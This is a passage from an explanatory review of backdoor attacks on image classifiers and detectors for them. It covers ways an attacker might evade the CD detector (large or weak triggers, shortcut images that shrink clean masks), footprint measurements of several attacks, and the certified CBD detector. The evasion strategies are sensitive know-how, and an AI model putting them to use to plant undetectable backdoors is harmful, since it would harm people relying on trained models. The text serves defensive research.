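How much stealth an attacker loses by using a large trigger depends on who looks at the images. A patch as large as a horse is obvious to anyone who sees the picture, but a team with millions of scraped images may never look at most of them. A large trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as a bright yellow raincoat, which can take up much of a photograph of a person without surprising anyone.

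The trigger can also be weaker in training than at test time, so a detector that checks the training set examines only the weaker version. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports an adaptive test of a different detector, in which the attacker varied the opacity of a SIG trigger and which parts of it appeared. The many poisoned images that escaped had a weak trigger, and the detector caught most of those with a strong one. This may not be the same trade-off, because weakly triggered training images can still plant a backdoor that a stronger trigger activates later, as the attack with faint sunglasses showed. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) found that the triggers in three newer attacks on CIFAR-10 changed the pixel values by about three times as much in total at test time as in training.

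Huang and colleagues report the altered training with only one penalty strength. For Nashville, that setting gave larger masks and an ASR of 15.6%, but a weaker penalty might have kept the ASR higher while still hiding some of the backdoored images. Showing a real trade-off would require varying the strength and plotting detection against ASR. The penalty also acts on the model's sensitivity to small changes in each pixel, which is only loosely related to the mask norm, so an attack aimed at the mask norm itself might do better.

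CD-L's performance also depends on the network. It worked best on ResNet-18 in the original benchmark and did poorly on PreActResNet-101 even against an ordinary BadNets patch, so an attacker might not need to adapt to the defence.

All three strategies try to make backdoor masks larger. An attacker could instead try to make clean masks smaller, for example by adding correctly labelled images that contain an easy shortcut. These images could then rank as high as the backdoor images on the defender's list. Huang and colleagues didn't test this attack, but their results on face photographs suggest that ordinary shortcuts can produce small masks.

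Their claim is therefore broader than their experiments support. Some obvious ways to evade CD had serious drawbacks for the attacker on one dataset and one network, but this doesn't show that every way does.

### Hidden in one respect, visible in another

Even if an attacker evades CD, the backdoor might leave traces that another detector could find. Tajalli and colleagues studied how common such traces are, using ten attacks, four datasets and two poisoning rates for most attacks. This gave 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models. They looked for the attack's "footprint" in three places:

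- In the input, they measured how much the trigger changes the image, both in pixel values and in appearance.
- In the features, they measured how clearly the model separates backdoor images from clean ones.
- In the parameters, they measured whether the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive or influential channels. (A channel is one of the parallel filters in a convolutional layer.)

The table shows average percentiles for six of the attacks, where 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 is the largest. The last column gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 at the higher poisoning rate.

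| Attack | Input | Features | Parameters | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 100% |
| BppAttack (slightly coarser colours) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 99.8% |
| Adap-Patch (patches, designed to blend in with clean features) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 30.1% |
| Narcissus (clean-label, calculated noise) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 100% |
| Grond (clean-label, designed to avoid sensitive channels) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 92.9% |
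| DFBA (patch, planted by editing the weights) | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 100% |

BppAttack had the smallest footprint in the input, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. BppAttack's changes to an image are almost invisible to a person, but its footprint inside the network is about as large as that of a crude patch.

Tajalli and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Measures of the input agreed fairly well with one another (0.66 on average), but hardly at all with measures of the features (−0.11) or the parameters (−0.24). The last figure is only weak evidence that hiding the trigger from people makes it easier to find in the weights, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.07 when Tajalli and colleagues allow for many of the models sharing an attack.

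A trigger that is hidden in one respect often remains visible in another, but not always. Grond was below the middle of the scale in all three places and still worked 92.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, although it did worse elsewhere and only one of its eight models reached an ASR of 80%. The percentiles also only compare these attacks with one another, so a future attack could be better hidden than any of them in every respect.

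The trade-off between footprint and attack success rate (ASR) also varied. For the input, there was almost none, since BppAttack and DFBA had small footprints and an ASR close to 100% in their best cases. For the features and parameters, the smallest footprints tended to come with a lower ASR. But Adap-Patch, whose ASR was only 30.1% at a poisoning rate of 5%, reached 92.2% at 0.3%, or 150 poisoned images. Tajalli and colleagues trained this 0.3% version 14 more times. Of the 15 runs, 13 had an ASR of at least 80%. On two of the three feature measures, all 15 had smaller footprints than the 28 comparison models.

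Results can also vary between training runs. When Tajalli and colleagues trained WaNet five times with different random seeds, its attack success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the footprints were smaller in the two runs with a weaker backdoor. A single adaptive test could therefore make an attack look weak or well hidden by chance.

The main difficulty for defenders is that they may not be able to find a footprint even when it is measurable. Nearly all of the measures require the trigger or the poisoned images, which defenders don't have. Only one, an estimate of how strongly each channel can influence the output, needs just the model's weights. Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten actual defences as a check, and found that each tends to respond to its own kind of footprint. They didn't test CD, and none of the measures captures how much of an image the model needs. It is still unknown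 whether an attack that enlarges CD's masks would be easier to find in other ways.

### A detector with a guarantee

Adaptive tests can only cover the attacks that somebody thought of. A certified detector comes with a proof that it will catch every attack that meets certain conditions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, proposed what they describe as the first certified backdoor detector. It checks whether random noise pushes images towards one particular class:

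1. Take one clean image from each of the $K$ classes that the model classifies correctly.
2. Add random noise to each image many times (1,024 in the experiments), and record how often the model predicts each class.
3. Average these shares over the $K$ images. The largest average is the local dominant probability (LDP).
4. Train a set of clean models with the same architecture as the suspect model, called shadow models, on a limited amount of clean data, and calculate their LDPs.
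5. Raise an alarm if the suspect model's LDP is higher than almost all of theirs. With 100 shadow models and the usual 5% significance level, it has to be higher than at least 95 of them.

Suppose a model has four classes and is tested on noisy copies of one image from each class. If the model is clean and moderate noise never changes its predictions, each class gets a quarter of the predictions, so the LDP is 0.25. In a backdoored model, noise might push 40% of the copies of the three non-target images into the target class. The LDP is then the target class's average share of the predictions, (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4 = 0.55.

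The guarantee comes from the overlap between noisy clean images and noisy triggered ones. If the trigger changes an image only slightly, adding noise to the clean image will often give nearly the same result as adding noise to the triggered one. If the trigger also keeps working under noise, many noisy copies of the clean image must end up in the target class too. Xiang and colleagues prove that CBD detects the attack whenever

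$$\Delta < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-s^*)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the $K$ images, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $s^*$ is the LDP needed for an alarm. The trigger's robustness, $\pi$, is the share of noisy triggered copies that get the target label, for the image where this share is lowest. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

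With $\sigma$ = 1 and $s^*$ = 0.4, a trigger that survives noise 95% of the time is certain to be caught if it moves the images by less than 1.90. For a trigger that survives 70% of the time, the limit falls to 0.78. The guarantee is strongest for triggers that are both subtle and robust, which attackers would normally want. To escape it, an attacker has to make the trigger larger or more fragile. Huang and colleagues claim a similar trade-off for CD, but this one is proved.

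The next table shows how often CBD detected three common triggers, with the share of attacks covered by the guarantee in brackets. Each figure for a trigger comes from 20 backdoored models.

| Dataset | False alarms | BadNets patch | Chessboard pattern | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0% | 90% (15%) | 95% (85%) | 95% (35%) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 95% (65%) | 100% (100%) | 90% (80%) |
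| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 75% (25%) | 100% (100%) | 60% (40%) |

CBD caught most of the BadNets models, but on the traffic signs its guarantee covered only 15% of them because the patch changes the image too much. For the others it caught, the evidence is only empirical, as it is for CD.

The false alarms on CIFAR-10 arose partly because Xiang and colleagues treated the 20% of shadow models with the highest LDPs as outliers, which lowers the threshold. With this setting, their limit on the false alarm rate approaches 24% as the number of shadow models grows, compared with 5% if they keep every shadow model. Keeping them all eliminated the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but reduced detection to 50% for BadNets and 45% for Blend. The limit assumes that clean models with more training data tend to have lower LDPs than the shadow models, which was true in the experiments.

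Unlike CD, CBD allows for an attacker who fully controls training. But it assumes a single trigger and a single target class, and it doesn't work for WaNet, whose warp fails under a little noise. A defender also can't check whether the guarantee covers a particular model, because that requires knowing the trigger. If CBD raises no alarm, the defender can rule out a trigger as small and robust as the guarantee requires, but not other backdoors.

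CBD also inspects whole models rather than single images. An alarm is a reason to distrust the model, and CBD estimates the target class, but it can't determine which training images to discard or whether a new photograph contains a trigger. CD addresses both questions, but Huang and colleagues don't prove a comparable guarantee for it.
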